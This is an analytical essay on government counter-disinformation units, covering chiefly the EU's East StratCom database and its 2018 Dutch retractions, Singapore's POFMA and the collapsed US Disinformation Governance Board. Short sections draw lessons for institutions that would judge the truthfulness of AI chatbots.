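# What government counter-disinformation units teach about institutions that judge the truthfulness of AI

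## What are counter-disinformation units, and why do they matter for AI?

A counter-disinformation unit is a government body that works to detect, expose or counter false or manipulative information. The European Union set one up in 2015 to answer Russian disinformation about Ukraine. Britain, Singapore and France later built their own, and the United States tried to in 2022 but failed. Some units only brief other officials. Others publish a verdict, meaning a finding that a particular statement or article is false, misleading or disinformation. A few can force a publisher or platform to act on the verdict.

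A truth arbiter is an institution whose verdicts on truth have consequences for other people. Much of the argument over counter-disinformation units is about whether a democracy should have truth arbiters and, if so, how to keep them from making mistakes or serving whoever is in power. The same questions now arise for AI because chatbots make factual statements to enormous numbers of people, somebody may have to judge those statements, and chatbots can themselves judge what people say. Governments have about a decade of experience, some of it bad, with judging whether statements are true.

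### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

A widely used vocabulary for harmful content comes from *Les désordres de l'information* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. The report sorts such content by whether it is false and whether the person behind it means harm, and gives an example of each kind from the French presidential election of 2017.

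Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm. For example, after the attack on the Champs-Élysées on 20 April 2017, people on social media passed on a rumour that a second policeman had died. They wanted to be useful and had not checked whether it was true.

Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, somebody cloned the website of the Belgian newspaper Le Soir and posted a story there claiming that Saudi Arabia was financing Emmanuel Macron. Global Voices' *Was Macron's Campaign for the French Presidency Financed by Saudi Arabia* (2017) reports that the clone had the same fonts and layout, a false news-agency byline, and links to the real newspaper. The far-right politician Marion Maréchal-Le Pen tweeted about the story, demanding transparency, and deleted the tweet half an hour later.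 If she believed it, the same false claim was disinformation on the cloned site and misinformation in her tweet. This is a practical problem for any counter-disinformation unit, because the label depends on what the person spreading the claim believed, and an analyst can't determine that from the text alone.

Malinformation is true information that somebody uses to do harm. Wardle and Derakhshan's example is the leak of emails from Macron's campaign, minutes before the pre-election media blackout began. The example is imperfect because the Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* describes the leaked material as a mixture of genuine emails and forged documents. *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the clearer example of editing a video to remove important context. Malinformation is the most awkward of the three for a government,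 because an official who acts against it is acting against true information.

Wardle and Derakhshan avoid the phrase "fake news". In First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*, they explained that the phrase is too crude and that politicians had taken it over to describe news organisations whose coverage they disliked.

The European Commission counts false or misleading information as disinformation if somebody spreads it for money or to deceive the public, and if it may cause public harm. A website that invents stories purely for advertising revenue can therefore qualify, even if its owner means no harm. The definition excludes reporting errors, satire and clearly identified partisan commentary. The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) points out that false information, unlike hate speech or terrorist material,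 is not illegal on its own. Counter-disinformation units therefore spend much of their time on lawful speech, and the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objects to this. Its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) accepts that much online content is untrue, but warns that attempts to regulate "misinformation" threaten free speech.

Some institutions avoid this difficulty by judging behaviour rather than whether content is false. EU officials now often speak of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which EUvsDisinfo's *The tools to understand and respond to disinformation* defines as a pattern of manipulative behaviour that is intentional, coordinated and usually legal. France's agency Viginum takes a similar approach. Its deputy head told the news site The Record that it acts only against foreign operations that use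 fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception, and does not determine whether individual claims are true (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). So it does not act against a false story that real French people spread under their own names.

### What a unit can do with its verdict

The powers of these units run from advice that never leaves the building to orders that make a statement disappear.

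Giving internal advice is the weakest power a counter-disinformation unit can have. The European Commission's communication department has run an internal network against disinformation since 2018, and the European Court of Auditors examined its first eleven meetings. Participants told each other what they had been doing, but the auditors found no link to policy and no evidence of concrete decisions. A mistake by a unit that only advises internally does the public very little harm.

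A unit can also publish verdicts. The EU's East StratCom task force, which dates from 2015, runs a public database of what it considers pro-Kremlin disinformation, with a link to each original and a short rebuttal. By April 2020 the database held more than 8,000 examples. Outside contractors help find them, but according to EUvsDisinfo "the final judgment" stays with the team. A verdict officially marks someone's article as disinformation but does not remove it from the internet.

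A referral is a notice from officials to a platform that a post may break the platform's own rules. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, now the National Security Online Information Team, sends referrals. According to the UK government's *Fact sheet on the CDU and RRU*, the unit may refer a post if it poses a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and officials think it breaches the platform's terms. The platform then decides what to do. The unit now refers relatively little content, with 180 pieces in 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, concedes that the government can't compel removal, but argues that the government's status as a "trusted flagger" gives it a special relationship with several networks. A referral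 ranks above a published verdict on the scale because it can lead to the post's removal.

Correction orders are legally binding, and Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) is the clearest example. POFMA Office's *Regulations* sets out two conditions for an order: a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore over the internet, and acting on it is in the public interest. The usual order leaves the post up. In November 2024, for instance, the Ministry of Home Affairs ordered a correction to Facebook and Instagram posts about executions and drug charges. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued MHA order to issue targeted correction directions to Meta Platforms* records that Meta had to alert users who had seen the posts and link to the government's version.

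The POFMA Office can also issue removal orders, the strongest power. In more serious cases, it can tell a person to stop communicating a statement or tell a company to disable access to it. POFMA Office's *About Us* states that the office issues directions on the instruction of ministers.

After a correction order, readers can compare the original claim with the government's correction and may conclude that the government is wrong, whereas a removal order leaves them with only the government's version.

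### False alarms and misses

A unit can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, where it judges a true or defensible statement to be false, and a miss, where it fails to catch a false statement.

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, because true and false statements can look alike. Some true statements look false because they are surprising, come from an unknown account, or can't be confirmed yet, while some false ones look respectable. If the unit judges more statements false, it will usually catch more false ones but also reject more true ones.

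Suppose, for illustration, that a unit reviews 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false. It would catch 60% of the false posts under a cautious rule and wrongly label 1% of the true ones as false. Under a more eager rule, it would catch 90% of the false posts but wrongly label 6% of the true ones as false.

| Rule | False posts caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 200 | 95 |
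| Eager | 450 | 50 | 570 |

The eager rule prevents 150 misses but adds 475 false alarms, and more than half of the unit's verdicts are now wrong. True posts greatly outnumber false ones in the example, so even a small error rate among true posts produces many false alarms. A unit that works only on a handful of notorious sources would get a much smaller share of its verdicts wrong.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. So can patience, but it gives rumours time to spread. In the hour after the Champs-Élysées attack, nobody outside the police could have known whether a second officer had died, so a unit would have had to either guess or let the rumour spread while it waited for confirmation.

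Where to draw the line is as much a political choice as a technical one. A false alarm harms the speaker and everyone who then disbelieves something true, while a miss harms the people who believe something false. Someone who worries mainly about vaccine rumours and someone who worries mainly about censorship can agree on every number in the table and still want different rules. False alarms do more harm when the unit has more power, which is a reason to require better evidence for a removal than for a briefing note.

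### Accuracy, procedure and authority

People may refuse to accept even a correct verdict, and they may have good reason, because accuracy is only one test. A second is procedure, meaning whether the unit heard the other side, gave its reasons, applied the same rule to friends and opponents, and allowed an appeal. A third is authority, meaning whether anybody gave the unit the right to rule on the matter.

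An institution can have one of these qualities without the others. An official who condemns an article on a hunch, without contacting its author, may happen to be right, while even a panel that holds a scrupulous hearing may reach the wrong answer. A university research group may be both careful and correct and still have no right to tell a newspaper what to print. Singapore's ministers have clear authority under an Act of Parliament, but that doesn't make any particular order accurate. The ministry that ordered the correction about executions and drug charges is also responsible for prisons and drug enforcement, so it was judging a dispute to which it was a party.

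The European Court of Auditors raised a doubt of this sort about East StratCom's website. It credited the project with raising awareness of Russian disinformation, but noted that the project's place inside the EU's diplomatic service raises questions about its independence, since readers could take its verdicts for the EU's official position. More accurate verdicts would not remove that doubt.

Some critics reject the authority of any such body. British MPs have endorsed the principle that neither government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth", according to *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. This position is serious but hard to apply, because the same set of principles calls for steps against misinformation that platforms amplify, and allows restrictions that are proportionate and necessary for purposes such as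 public safety and health. Somebody still has to decide which posts are misinformation. Viginum judges conduct instead. Others would keep the judgement but change who controls it. Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told Martin that there is a real difference between a centre inside the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, and an agency accountable to Parliament.

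Defenders and critics of counter-disinformation units often argue about different questions. Defenders say a unit's judgments were nearly all accurate, while critics reply that it had no right to make them, and both can be correct.

### The two questions about AI

The first question, who should judge whether an AI system's statements are true, already matters in practice. In *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, traced five false stories about France that a Russian operation spread between December 2024 and March 2025. The posts drew 55.8 million views, and NewsGuard found that leading chatbots readily repeated the stories. People who consult a chatbot for facts can then receive the falsehood without a foreign agent reaching them directly.

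Only some of the lessons from government counter-disinformation units apply to institutions that judge AI. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed bodies to test AI systems and rule on their statements. It argued that AI systems could face stricter standards than people do, partly because an AI system's right to lie may matter less than a person's. That weakens the free-speech objection but doesn't remove it, since people also have an interest in what they can read and ask. Definitions of disinformation also depend on the speaker's intent, and it is unclear what a chatbot intends, if anything. The danger of capture, in which political or commercial interests take over a judging body, applies fully to AI. *Truthful AI* warned that capture could turn a truthfulness standard into a tool of censorship and propaganda.

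The second question is what happens when an AI system judges people's statements. A platform might use a model to label posts, or a voter might ask a chatbot whether a candidate's claim is true. Here the speaker is a person, so the objections to government units apply fully. The model strikes some balance between false alarms and misses, whether or not anybody chose that balance deliberately, and a person whose statement it labels false may have nobody to appeal to.

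A fault in one widely used AI model can give millions of people the same wrong answer or verdict at once, whereas a newspaper's error misleads its own readers. Anyone who gained control of the model's standard of truth could influence just as many people.

### From 2015 to 2026

- **2015.** In March the leaders of the EU's 28 member states call for a response to Russia's disinformation campaigns. East StratCom starts work on 1 September.
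- **2017–2018.** The EU adds task forces for its southern neighbourhood and the Western Balkans, then adopts an action plan against disinformation in December 2018.
- **2019.** British ministers set up the Counter Disinformation Unit to protect European elections from foreign interference, by the Free Speech Union's account. Singapore's law takes effect on 2 October, the date given in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019).
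- **2020.** The World Health Organization describes the wave of false claims about Covid-19 as an "infodemic". The British unit's work widens to include posts by members of the public, the Free Speech Union reports.
- **2021.** France creates Viginum. The European Court of Auditors reports on the EU's efforts, and Evans and colleagues publish their proposals for AI.
- **2022.** The US Department of Homeland Security tries to set up a Disinformation Governance Board. Its former director, Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, writes that the attempt "miserably failed".
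- **2025.** NewsGuard finds chatbots repeating Russian fabrications about France.
- **2026.** On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham announces a National Centre for Information Defence for Britain. By late October Poland has opened a national centre and Austria is planning one, while opponents of the British centre are already calling it censorship, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Two months after the announcement the government still hasn't defined the centre's remit, as Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) notes.

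## How did the EU's East StratCom unit decide what was disinformation?

The EU's East StratCom task force has published thousands of verdicts on its website, EUvsDisinfo. It tested whether an article was false and whether the article matched the Kremlin's usual messaging. In the cases outsiders have examined most closely, the second test seems to have counted for more.

### A mandate about Russia

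In March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, EU leaders asked their foreign policy chief to plan a response to "Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns". Countries near Russia wanted broad measures, while others preferred a narrower response that would not antagonise Moscow, according to *Crucial EU Initiative that Outs Kremlin Lies Under Fire* (Coynash, 2018), a Ukrainian human rights group's defence of the unit.

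The new task force joined the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Its three jobs were to promote EU policies in six eastern neighbours, including Ukraine, support independent media there, and improve the EU's response to Russian disinformation. The first job is hard to combine with the third, because people who want a policy to look good may struggle to judge fairly the articles that make it look bad. In a 2018 debate in the Dutch lower house, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vrijheid van meningsuiting en vrije pers*, the Christian Democrat MP Van der Molen said EUvsDisinfo had gone wrong by wanting to defend European policy as well as look at the facts.

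The mandate also covered only disinformation from Russia. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that EU leaders had defined the task around a single foreign actor instead of the need to protect Europe from disinformation whatever its source. Disinformation that began inside the EU was outside the mandate, so before the unit could list an article from, say, a Dutch newspaper, it had to connect the article to Russia.

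The auditors added that East StratCom's mandate was political and had no firm legal foundation. It came from a sentence agreed at a summit, whereas Singapore's ministers work under an Act that defines when they may issue a correction order.

The unit also had very little money. It began without its own budget, and the EEAS and the European Commission paid for it from administrative funds. Schultz (2018) reported in *EU counter-disinformation efforts in disarray* that its first dedicated budget, €1.1 million from the European Parliament, came in 2018. By then the database held about 3,800 cases in 18 languages. Staffing figures for the task force alone are hard to find, but in October 2020 the entire strategic communications division, with three regional task forces and a data team, had 37 people. Many were on loan from national governments or on contracts of at most six years, and the auditors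 warned that the division kept losing expertise as they left. A team of this size can't read 18 languages well, so it depended on other people to find articles and explain what was in them.

### How an article entered the database

The Dutch interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, told MPs in the 2018 debate that a few officials worked with a network of volunteers, not paid by the EU, who were supposed to look for disinformation. She admitted that the network was not working well. An EU spokesperson told the journalism institute Poynter (2018) that a team reviewed every item and that anyone could report a mistake through the website.

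The unit had few written rules for deciding what was disinformation. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, asked the EEAS for documents on how it defined disinformation, chose its partners and reported cases. The EEAS replied that no such documents existed and referred him to the leaders' decision of 2015. When he asked again, it sent him a statement from the EUvsDisinfo website. Alemanno, Brogi and colleagues (2018) summarise it. The unit included a message if it was both factually false and from, or in line with, "usual pro-Kremlin disinformation messaging". Inclusion did not mean that the outlet had links to the Kremlin or had tried to deceive anyone. The unit did not systematically contact the outlets it listed.

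The usual definition of disinformation requires an intention to deceive or to gain something. The unit's criteria required neither, so some of its entries could have been honest mistakes. It still filed all of them as "disinformation cases" and, until February 2018, called the publishers "disinforming outlets". A reader who missed the disclaimer would reasonably have concluded that the outlet was lying.

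A report belongs in the database only if it is both false and in line with pro-Kremlin messaging, and these two criteria are easy to confuse. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a Ukrainian official took bribes. The report doesn't belong in the database because it is true, even if Russian state television makes the same point every evening. A false story that flatters Ukraine doesn't belong there either, because it doesn't help the Kremlin. The messaging criterion is a sensible way for a unit with a mandate about Russia to choose which false statements to focus on, but it is weak evidence that a statement is false, because propagandists use plenty of true statements too.

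The unit sometimes worded the falsity test more loosely. Schultz quotes a description of the listed articles as giving a "partial, distorted or false view or interpretation" and spreading key pro-Kremlin messages. Almost every opinion column gives a partial view of something, so if a partial view is enough, whether an article is listed depends almost entirely on whether it spreads those messages.

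Some entries suggest that the unit applied the looser wording. Hins (2018), a professor of media law at Leiden, notes in a short article, *EU vs Disinfo*, that the unit interpreted disinformation broadly on its website. His example is a farcical Russian video warning people what might happen if they didn't vote in the presidential election, such as having to take in gay lodgers. Two lawyers who had acted against the EU gave another example on the media law blog Inforrm (2018). They said the unit had listed a 2016 article by the American politician Ron Paul, who wrote that the fight against fake news was a war on free speech and could lead to censorship. If the lawyers describe the entry fairly, the unit treated a political opinion as a factual error. Anyone who trains an AI model on the database would also be teaching it this mixture of criteria.

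### Three Dutch articles

The unit's best-known mistakes involved three Dutch articles, which were all critical of Ukraine or unhelpful to it. Coynash dates them to 2015, the unit's first year.

The first appeared in De Gelderlander, an ordinary regional newspaper. It reported a press conference by the maker of the Buk missile that had shot down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. EUvsDisinfo explained the listing by saying, "The outlet uncritically reports the disinformation pushed by pro-Kremlin outlets." The newspaper answered that reporting a claim is different from endorsing it, and that other media had covered the press conference without getting the same label.

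The newspaper accurately reported that the company had made certain claims. The claims themselves were false, according to Peter Burger of Leiden University, who coordinates a Dutch fact-checking project. Burger told Poynter that quoting the company without saying its claims were false was everyday journalistic practice, although a fact-checker would probably disagree. The unit had a point, since a false claim can mislead readers whether or not the newspaper endorses it, but that is a criticism of the newspaper's journalism and doesn't make its report false.

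The second article, by a freelance journalist, appeared on the news site The Post Online. It described a political discussion in which several people criticised Ukraine. The unit wrote that the article "seems to be aimed only at worsening the image of Ukraine". This is a guess about motive, and an article meant to damage a country's image can still be entirely accurate.

The third came from GeenStijl, a sarcastic, right-leaning, anti-EU blog. EUvsDisinfo summarised the article as claiming that Ukraine was corrupt, "fascistic" and a centre of drug and labour trafficking. Its rebuttal read: "Repeats older disinformation about regime in Ukraine. No supporting facts given." The outlets' lawyers replied that the article was full of links to sources and that the summary ignored its irony. Schenk (2018) reported in *Dutch Newspaper And Two Websites Sue European Union Over Fake News Accusations*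 that GeenStijl also accused the unit of misquoting it and acting at the request of a pro-Ukrainian public relations group.

None of the three rebuttals identifies a false sentence and shows that it is false.

After GeenStijl's complaint, the EEAS changed the phrase "disinforming outlet" to "outlets where the disinformation appeared" on 2 February 2018. It also removed the GeenStijl and Post Online entries, and blamed the GeenStijl entry on a translation error, which GeenStijl disputed. But according to the lawyers' account in Inforrm, it refused to publish a correction and still insisted it was right about De Gelderlander. On 19 February the three publishers issued a writ demanding permanent removal and a published correction, with a penalty of €20,000 for every day of delay. The hearing was due in Amsterdam on 14 March.

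On 6 March 2018, Dutch MPs passed a motion by a Socialist and a member of the prime minister's liberal party, the VVD. In the motion, the text of which is in Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties OJCS-raad van 15 februari 2018* (2018), the MPs stated that EUvsDisinfo had wrongly branded three Dutch publications as fake news, that no government institution, national or European, should label the free press in this way, and that the Dutch government should press for the website to be abolished. Ten parties, from the far left to the far right, voted in favour, and three voted against.

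Two days later the task force published a retraction, which *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (Schenk, 2018) reproduced in full. The task force admitted that it had "wrongly included" all three articles and promised to improve its internal procedures, but it did not explain what had gone wrong with any of them.

Other people's explanations conflict. Coynash attributes two of the entries to translation errors and the third to a misleading headline, which the editor later changed. Schultz heard from insiders that "a couple" were real errors and that the unit had withdrawn the other because of political pressure. Hins suspects that the checkers didn't know Dutch and relied on a translation program. Bad translation may well explain why somebody misread GeenStijl's irony, but it doesn't explain the other two labels. A fluent Dutch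 speaker could have objected just as easily to uncritical reporting or to an article's effect on Ukraine's image.

The publishers dropped the case after the retraction, so no court ruled on the dispute. Hins doubts that the Amsterdam court could have heard it, because the EU has immunity in national courts, and thinks the publishers should have gone to the EU's court in Luxembourg. Suing there over three lines in a database would have been daunting for a small website.

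Ollongren had supported more capacity for the unit in November 2017. DutchNews.nl's *Cabinet to lobby Brussels to abolish 'fake news' watchdog* (2018) reports that after the vote she agreed to lobby for the unit's abolition. She later told MPs that the Netherlands had found no allies. Other governments understood the complaint but preferred to make the unit more professional, which she put down to their greater fear of Russia. She also reminded MPs that several of the countries most worried about disinformation had lived under totalitarian governments and knew what it was like to have no free press.

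Better procedures would not have satisfied the MPs behind the motion. One of them, the Socialist Kwint, told Ollongren that he objected in principle to Brussels officials labelling articles true or false, and that the three errors were only an additional reason for the motion. In February 2022 another MP, Van Houwelingen, again proposed abolition in *Motie van het lid Van Houwelingen* (2022) and compared EUvsDisinfo to Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

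### How many other verdicts were wrong?

Defenders of the unit thought the Dutch had lost all sense of proportion. Alice Stollmeyer, a Dutch pro-democracy activist, told Schultz that any company would be thrilled with an error rate below one percent, as the unit's was. The unit had retracted three of 3,800 cases, or about 0.08%. Coynash also argues that three mistakes in three years "is hardly a bad record". Seventeen experts who signed an article defending the unit blamed the mistakes on a difficult start and a flagrant lack of money and staff.

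According to the outlets' lawyers, however, the EU fully admitted its errors only after their clients had gone to court, days before the hearing. We know about these three mistakes partly because the publishers could afford lawyers. A complaint was enough to get two of the entries removed, although the lawyers say it came with a threat of litigation. De Gelderlander belonged to a large publishing group, and it took a lawsuit and a vote in parliament to get its entry withdrawn and a public correction for all three outlets.

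Both sides were arguing over how many entries were wrong, which nobody had measured. The unit had admitted three errors, but it admitted an error only if the publisher found out about the entry, cared enough to complain, and got the officials who had made the decision to agree that it was wrong. The unit didn't notify the outlets it listed, and its complaints page existed only in English. Plenty of wrong entries could therefore have gone unacknowledged.

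If *N* is the number of entries, *e* the share that are wrong, and *p* the share of wrong entries that end in a retraction, the expected number of retractions is *N* × *e* × *p*. We know that there were three retractions among about 3,800 entries. We don't know *p*, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of wrong entries that end in a retraction | Wrong entries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
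| 100% | 3 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 300 | 7.9% |

Stollmeyer's figure is therefore a lower bound, and the true rate could be close to it or a hundred times higher. Even that bound holds only if all three retractions were deserved, and Schultz's insiders doubted one of them.

An average would also hide differences between sources. According to Poynter, the database ranged from blatant propaganda to seemingly anything that the Russian state channel RT published. If most entries come from outlets that lie often, a careless checker will still be right most of the time. The same checker could do much worse with independent European newspapers, which a wrong label hurts most. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of entries, with extra ones from independent media, against the original articles in their original language.

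In 2020, Stephen Hutchings and Vera Tolz, two British scholars of Russian media, did check some of the originals when they looked at the unit's work on Covid-19. They argued that it had taken sentences out of context and summarised them misleadingly. Their criticism resembles GeenStijl's complaint, and it came years after the difficult start that defenders had blamed for the Dutch errors. But we can't learn how common bad entries are from complaints or from critics who go looking for them.

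### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In March 2018 Alemanno and three colleagues complained about the unit to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and can recommend changes but not order them. Their complaint was mostly about procedure. The abstract of the published complaint, *Is the EU Disinformation Review Compliant with EU Law?*, calls the project well-intentioned but argues that it violated freedom of expression and the right to good administration.

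The complainants objected that the unit did not notify publishers before or after listing them and gave them no chance to be heard. They also said it failed in its duty to give reasons, because it had no consistent method and often used stock phrases such as "No supporting facts given". They argued that labels like the one on De Gelderlander would discourage journalists from reporting what other people say. They cited the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that a general duty on journalists to distance themselves from quotations is incompatible with the role of the press.

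In the account by Alemanno and colleagues, the EEAS used the phrase "ad hoc" to describe how it chose its partners, which it did case by case. The complainants charged that it had "conceded" that its fact-checking method was "ad hoc", a larger admission that it may not have made. The EEAS's first reply, that it had no documents defining disinformation, was stronger evidence for their complaint.

They wanted the unit to publish its method for checking facts and choosing partners, and to set up a procedure for publishers to respond. If it couldn't do both, they wrote, it should shut down. Both requests seem reasonable. If somebody had emailed GeenStijl before publishing the entry, it could have pointed to its links and the irony. The unit's supporters replied that it had acknowledged and corrected the Dutch errors. That is true, but it doesn't help a publisher who never learns that there is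 an entry to correct.

Notifying publishers would have added work for the unit's small staff, which already listed well over a thousand cases a year. Many of these cases came from Russian state media, which could have kept the staff busy with correspondence. The unit could have avoided most of this work by writing only to publishers with no known link to the Russian state.

### The 2021 audit

The European Court of Auditors examined the unit's work up to September 2020, two and a half years after the Dutch retractions. By then the database had grown to more than 9,700 cases. None of the three regional task forces, including East StratCom, had anyone whose job was to assess how well they worked and what they should improve. The auditors also observed that some of the published cases posed no threat to EU democracies.

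The EEAS answered that there is no established method for measuring the impact of disinformation or of the work against it. That is a fair reply about impact, since it is very hard to know what readers would have believed without the website. But it doesn't address accuracy, which a few independent readers could check by reviewing a sample of entries. The EEAS accepted a recommendation to evaluate the task forces' operations regularly, with a target date of mid-2022, but the recommendation didn't specifically call for checking whether the verdicts were right.

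The auditors then asked whether a public authority should run EUvsDisinfo or whether a civil society organisation should take it over. They left the question open, and their formal recommendations don't mention a transfer. The EEAS defended the project as a "well-established brand" that was "clearly anchored" in its own role. This defence is hard to reconcile with the EEAS's claim that the website is independent and does not represent the EU's official position.

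Burger had already argued for transferring the work in 2018. He thought the unit was much too close to policymakers to look independent, and preferred watchdogs outside government, with public money if necessary. Coynash opposed handing the work to national institutions. She wrote that Poland's government had taken control of public broadcasting and was using it to dismiss legitimate criticism as fake news, and that an EU body was more likely to resist that kind of capture. Her argument works against national governments but not against Burger's proposal, since a university or a charity isn't part of a government.

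Hins makes a better case for keeping some official role. He accepts that EUvsDisinfo misread the Dutch articles and thinks a press council is better suited to judging journalism. But he finds it unrealistic to expect a government to stay silent while hostile trolls try to disrupt society with false stories, and suggests it may even have a moral duty to inform people. A government can do this without posing as a neutral judge. If the EEAS replies in its own name to a Russian claim about EU policy, readers know who is speaking and can allow for its interests. The problem arises when it keeps a public list of other people's articles labelled as disinformation but says the list isn't its official position.

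### The database in 2026

Despite criticism, EUvsDisinfo still publishes individual entries and weekly reviews, according to *EU vs Disinfo*, a description of the feed by the software company Filigran. The EEAS now also does more work on manipulative behaviour, and in 2025 it opened what it calls a FIMI Situational Awareness Hub, but EUvsDisinfo still judges content.

The website now also faces a more dangerous opponent than the Dutch parliament, the Lukashenko government in Belarus. In August 2026 the EEAS's *Belarus* (2026) condemned that government for designating EUvsDisinfo an "extremist" information source, and accused it of trying to cut Belarusians off from independent information.

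Officially, the project is run much as it was before. In early 2026 EUvsDisinfo still described itself on the social network Bluesky as the East StratCom task force, with the disclaimer "Not official EU position". That January it used the account to argue that Vladimir Putin would be a "horrible pick" for any "Board of Peace", because he had rejected every peace deal in 2025. This is political advocacy, even if many Europeans would agree with it, and it comes from the same officials who decide which articles about Russia and Ukraine are disinformation.

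## Why did the US Disinformation Governance Board collapse?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 and suspended it three weeks later. The board never issued a verdict, whereas East StratCom is still running after admitting three wrong ones and losing a vote in the Dutch parliament. The board was mainly an internal committee, but DHS explained it so badly that few people outside the department understood this. A better launch would have helped, but probably not enough to save the board, because many critics did not want a domestic security agency to have one.

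### From charter to termination

DHS handles border control, disaster relief and the protection of elections and infrastructure. It says its agencies had dealt with false information for nearly ten years before the board existed. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the disaster agency FEMA corrected rumours about drinking water and shelter locations. The board was meant to organise this work better. Most of the public dates below come from Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* (2022), and the earlier dates come from internal papers.

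- **September 2021.** Two senior officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, send the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, three options for organising the work. He chooses a governance board.
- **February 2022.** Mayorkas signs the charter. DHS does not announce it.
- **27 April.** A congresswoman asks Mayorkas about Spanish-language disinformation, and he mentions the board in his reply. Nina Jankowicz, an expert on Russian disinformation, tweets that she is its director.
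- **28–29 April.** Senator Josh Hawley demands that DHS dissolve the board. Jack Posobiec, a far-right activist, calls it a "Ministry of Truth".
- **2 May.** DHS publishes a fact sheet and promises quarterly reports to Congress.
- **4–5 May.** Mayorkas tells senators that the board has not yet met. Republican state attorneys general demand its abolition.
- **18 May.** DHS suspends the board and Jankowicz resigns. Mayorkas gives two former officials 75 days to review it.
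- **7 June.** Senators Charles Grassley and Hawley release internal documents.
- **24 August.** The department's advisory council adopts the review, and Mayorkas terminates the board the same day.

### What the board could do

The board's charter, published by the Office of Senator Grassley (2022), describes a committee of senior officials, with co-chairs from the department's policy and legal offices. The nine other members came from agencies such as FEMA, CISA and Customs and Border Protection, and from offices including intelligence, privacy and civil rights. The committee had to meet at least once a quarter and would vote if members could not agree. Jankowicz (2025) told a House subcommittee that the board had no budget and that she was its only full-time employee.

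The board's first job was to review how the parts of DHS handled false information and whether they obeyed the law. It would then write guidance for them on matters like privacy, research contracts and dealings with companies. FEMA and the other agencies would still respond to rumours themselves. The charter gave the board no power to publish verdicts, order corrections or make a platform remove anything, so the board belongs near the bottom of the scale of powers, with the units that only advise other officials.

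DHS told Hawley that the board had no "operational authority or capability". That is true in the sense that the board could not run its own campaign against a rumour. But it could influence agencies' operations a good deal, because its members had to make sure their agencies followed its decisions, and agencies were supposed to consult it before seeking money for work on disinformation.

The board's role had also grown during drafting. In September 2021 Silvers and Vinograd recommended a board that "would not play a role in coordinating or overseeing operations". Under the final charter, it was to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" the department's efforts, which means stopping agencies from duplicating or contradicting each other. The final charter also made it the department's contact point for companies and other outsiders, whereas an earlier draft had made it one of several. That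 draft had promised that the work would be "speaker-agnostic", looking at false stories and not at who spread them. The final charter omits this promise, which would have been a useful protection against political bias.

No one defined the board's subject in writing. The charter covers misinformation, disinformation and malinformation "that threatens homeland security", but does not define the three terms or the threat. The September memo uses "disinformation" for all three and describes them all as false, although malinformation is by definition true.

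Silvers and Vinograd saw the danger and wrote that DHS should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth" and should respond only where there are "clear, objective facts". But one of their examples of such facts was medical evidence about Covid, and they listed claims about the efficacy of masks among the disinformation that worried them. Evidence about a new disease changes, sometimes within months, so a department that treats it as settled will eventually label a true claim as disinformation.

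### What officials said in public

Mayorkas first presented the board as a way to fight disinformation. He told the House hearing that the goal was to bring the department's resources together "to address this threat", according to *What exactly will new DHS ‘Disinformation Governance Board’ do?* (Ramirez Uribe and Cercone, 2022), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He also said it would help DHS "more effectively combat" threats to election security, according to The Washington Post's *The tempest over DHS’s Disinformation Governance Board* (2022).

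A week later he was presenting the board as a way to restrain the people who fight disinformation, telling the Senate on 4 May that it would write "guidelines, standards, guardrails" to keep DHS agencies from infringing on free speech and privacy. The fact sheet of 2 May had already described it as an internal working group with the explicit goal of protecting those rights. Yet PBS reported that on the same day the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, recommended the board to anyone worried about migration as "the kind of apparatus that's working to address disinformation".

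Both descriptions have some basis in the charter, which covers fighting disinformation and protecting rights. But officials kept mentioning only one of these purposes at a time, and when they emphasized protecting rights after a week of criticism, it looked like a retreat.

Two of the reassurances were also misleading. Mayorkas said on CNN that "we in the Department of Homeland Security" do not monitor American citizens. PBS corrected him, because DHS has broad authority to track and collect data on citizens. He may have been thinking only of the board, but he was speaking about the whole department. DHS also said the board focused on foreign disinformation and not on American citizens, but the September memo discussed domestic extremists and conspiracy theories about the 2020 election.

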